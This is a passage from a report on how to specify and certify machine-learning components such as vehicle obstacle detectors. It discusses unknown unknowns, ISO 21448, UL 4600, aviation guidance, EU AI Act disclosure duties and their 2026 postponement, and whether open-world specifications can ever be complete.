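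Since no search is complete, the specification also needs a procedure for reporting what people find later. In the Bosch paper *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee compare an unknown unknown to an undiscovered planet. Astronomers who know of only two planets can predict their orbits well until a third disturbs them, which shows that the model itself is wrong, not just its numbers. Gansch and Adee think that safeguards built in beforehand can hardly cope with unknown unknowns, and that observing products in use works better. Safeguards like Simplex can handle some unforeseen faults inside a component, but not an object that every sensor misses.

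For the detector, the supplier might commit to telling every customer within 24 hours about any newly found failure that could cause a collision. Customers would send the supplier recordings of every obstacle the detector missed. Such a report would still have come too late to prevent the second Waymo collision in Phoenix.

### What the standards add

ISO 21448, published in 2022, classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. The low sun starts as an unknown, unsafe scenario for the integrator. Once a test drive makes it known, a better camera could make it safe, or the manufacturer can exclude it from the operating conditions. The standard sets no numerical limit on risk. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable risk and must argue that the remaining risk from known and unknown unsafe scenarios meets it. For the unknown scenarios, the evidence has to come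 from methods that need no list of causes, such as driving without failures.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", ISO's term for a document that is not yet a full international standard. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe. It also requires companies to keep checking after release whether the argument still holds, but it does not set a pass mark for performance.

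In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, which covers the development of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to define operating conditions for the machine-learning component as well as for the system around it. For example, a landing camera may need limits on the sun's angle that the rest of the aircraft does not need. These operating conditions correspond to the first item in the detector's specification.

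### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has disclosure rules that resemble part of the list. For systems the act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy users can expect, the metrics behind it, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. A supplier that knew about the low sun would have to disclose it. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems should also be resilient to errors and faults.

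Neither article prescribes a metric, so a supplier could declare 99% accuracy per frame, which does not show how failures cluster. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) explains that the law is so general because it covers many techniques and uses, which makes it "inherently difficult" to derive criteria that are both general and useful. Article 15 leaves the problem partly to future benchmarks and measurement methods, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to inform.

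These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as AI that serves as a safety component.

Even then, Articles 13 and 15 will not apply directly to most of the machines this report concerns. Only a handful of the act's articles apply to products in Section B of Annex I. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows that Section B already included vehicles and civil aviation. The 2026 regulation moved machinery there too, which affects many robots.

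The AI Act's requirements can still affect these products through other laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. For machinery, the Commission must go further and add requirements that reflect those of the AI Act, to apply by 2 August 2028. The act's final provisions, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, also cover motor vehicles. How much a detector's supplier will have to tell a carmaker therefore depends on the vehicle rules the Commission adopts.

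The 2026 regulation also changed a rule on suppliers. A company that provides a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the act, and breaches can now lead to fines. The rule would help with sealed units, but it does not apply directly to Section B products.

### Whether anyone can specify an open world

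All of this assumes that even an incomplete specification is worth writing. Rueß and Burton point out that current safety certification requires a correct and complete specification before a system enters service, which they consider impossible for AI systems in open environments. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) object for a similar reason to established risk analysis, which assumes that engineers can analyse all the causes of risk at the design stage and build in a remedy for each. They call this unrealistic for environments as complex as a city street. They expect designers to rely more on safeguards that act while the system runs, and see simulation and testing as the only realistic way to assess a whole system.

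*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) notes that engineers can conceive of many conditions that no current specification language can describe, and that even for those they can describe, the right response may be unclear. In one of its examples, customers could reasonably ask whether a robot that parks cars would notice a child left inside a car or a pet asleep underneath one, and what it would do next. Another example is a cleaning robot, whose specification could describe the actions it should take, the kinds of dirt it should remove or how the floor should look afterwards. It is not obvious which is best. Traffic rules can also be imprecise. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can but not "cut in", and they have to judge the distance themselves.

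These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will write a complete specification of good driving, but weaker reasons against specifying a component. The braking proof requires only one bound on the detector's error and a few facts about the brakes, the road and the timing. It does not require a list of everything that can lie on a road, or a definition of considerate driving. Harel and colleagues themselves recommend languages with powerful abstraction, so that engineers need not describe every new kind of object. "Any solid object at least 30 cm high" is a modest example of such abstraction.

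Engineers can also extend an incomplete specification without repeating the proofs that use it. If the supplier adds a promise about false obstacles or dusk, the new contract refines the old one and the 38 m proof remains valid. But if the supplier withdraws a promise, for example by excluding low sun, the car loses its guarantee in those conditions, and the integrator has to find another safeguard or keep the car off the road at those times. It is therefore safer for an integrator to start with a few well-supported promises and ask for more later than to start with broad ones that the supplier may have to withdraw.

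Researchers already work this way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a simulated warehouse competition in which a team monitored one safety property, the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker, and left the robots otherwise free to compete. In another case, an underwater vehicle has to follow a pipe through currents that engineers only partly understand. The engineers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and some aspects of the control loop, and used simulation to check their models.

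Partial proofs leave part of the objection unanswered. The warehouse monitor would not notice if a robot dropped a heavy box on the worker, and a proof about stopping distances would not prevent the car from braking for an obstacle that isn't there. Someone still has to decide which requirements matter, and may overlook one. Sifakis and Harel still favour using models, combined with machine learning in a hybrid design, and testing the system as a whole. For a black-box component, changing certification would be more practical. If regulators insist on completeness, suppliers have a reason to hide what they do not know, whereas an integrator can plan around a gap that the supplier has declared.
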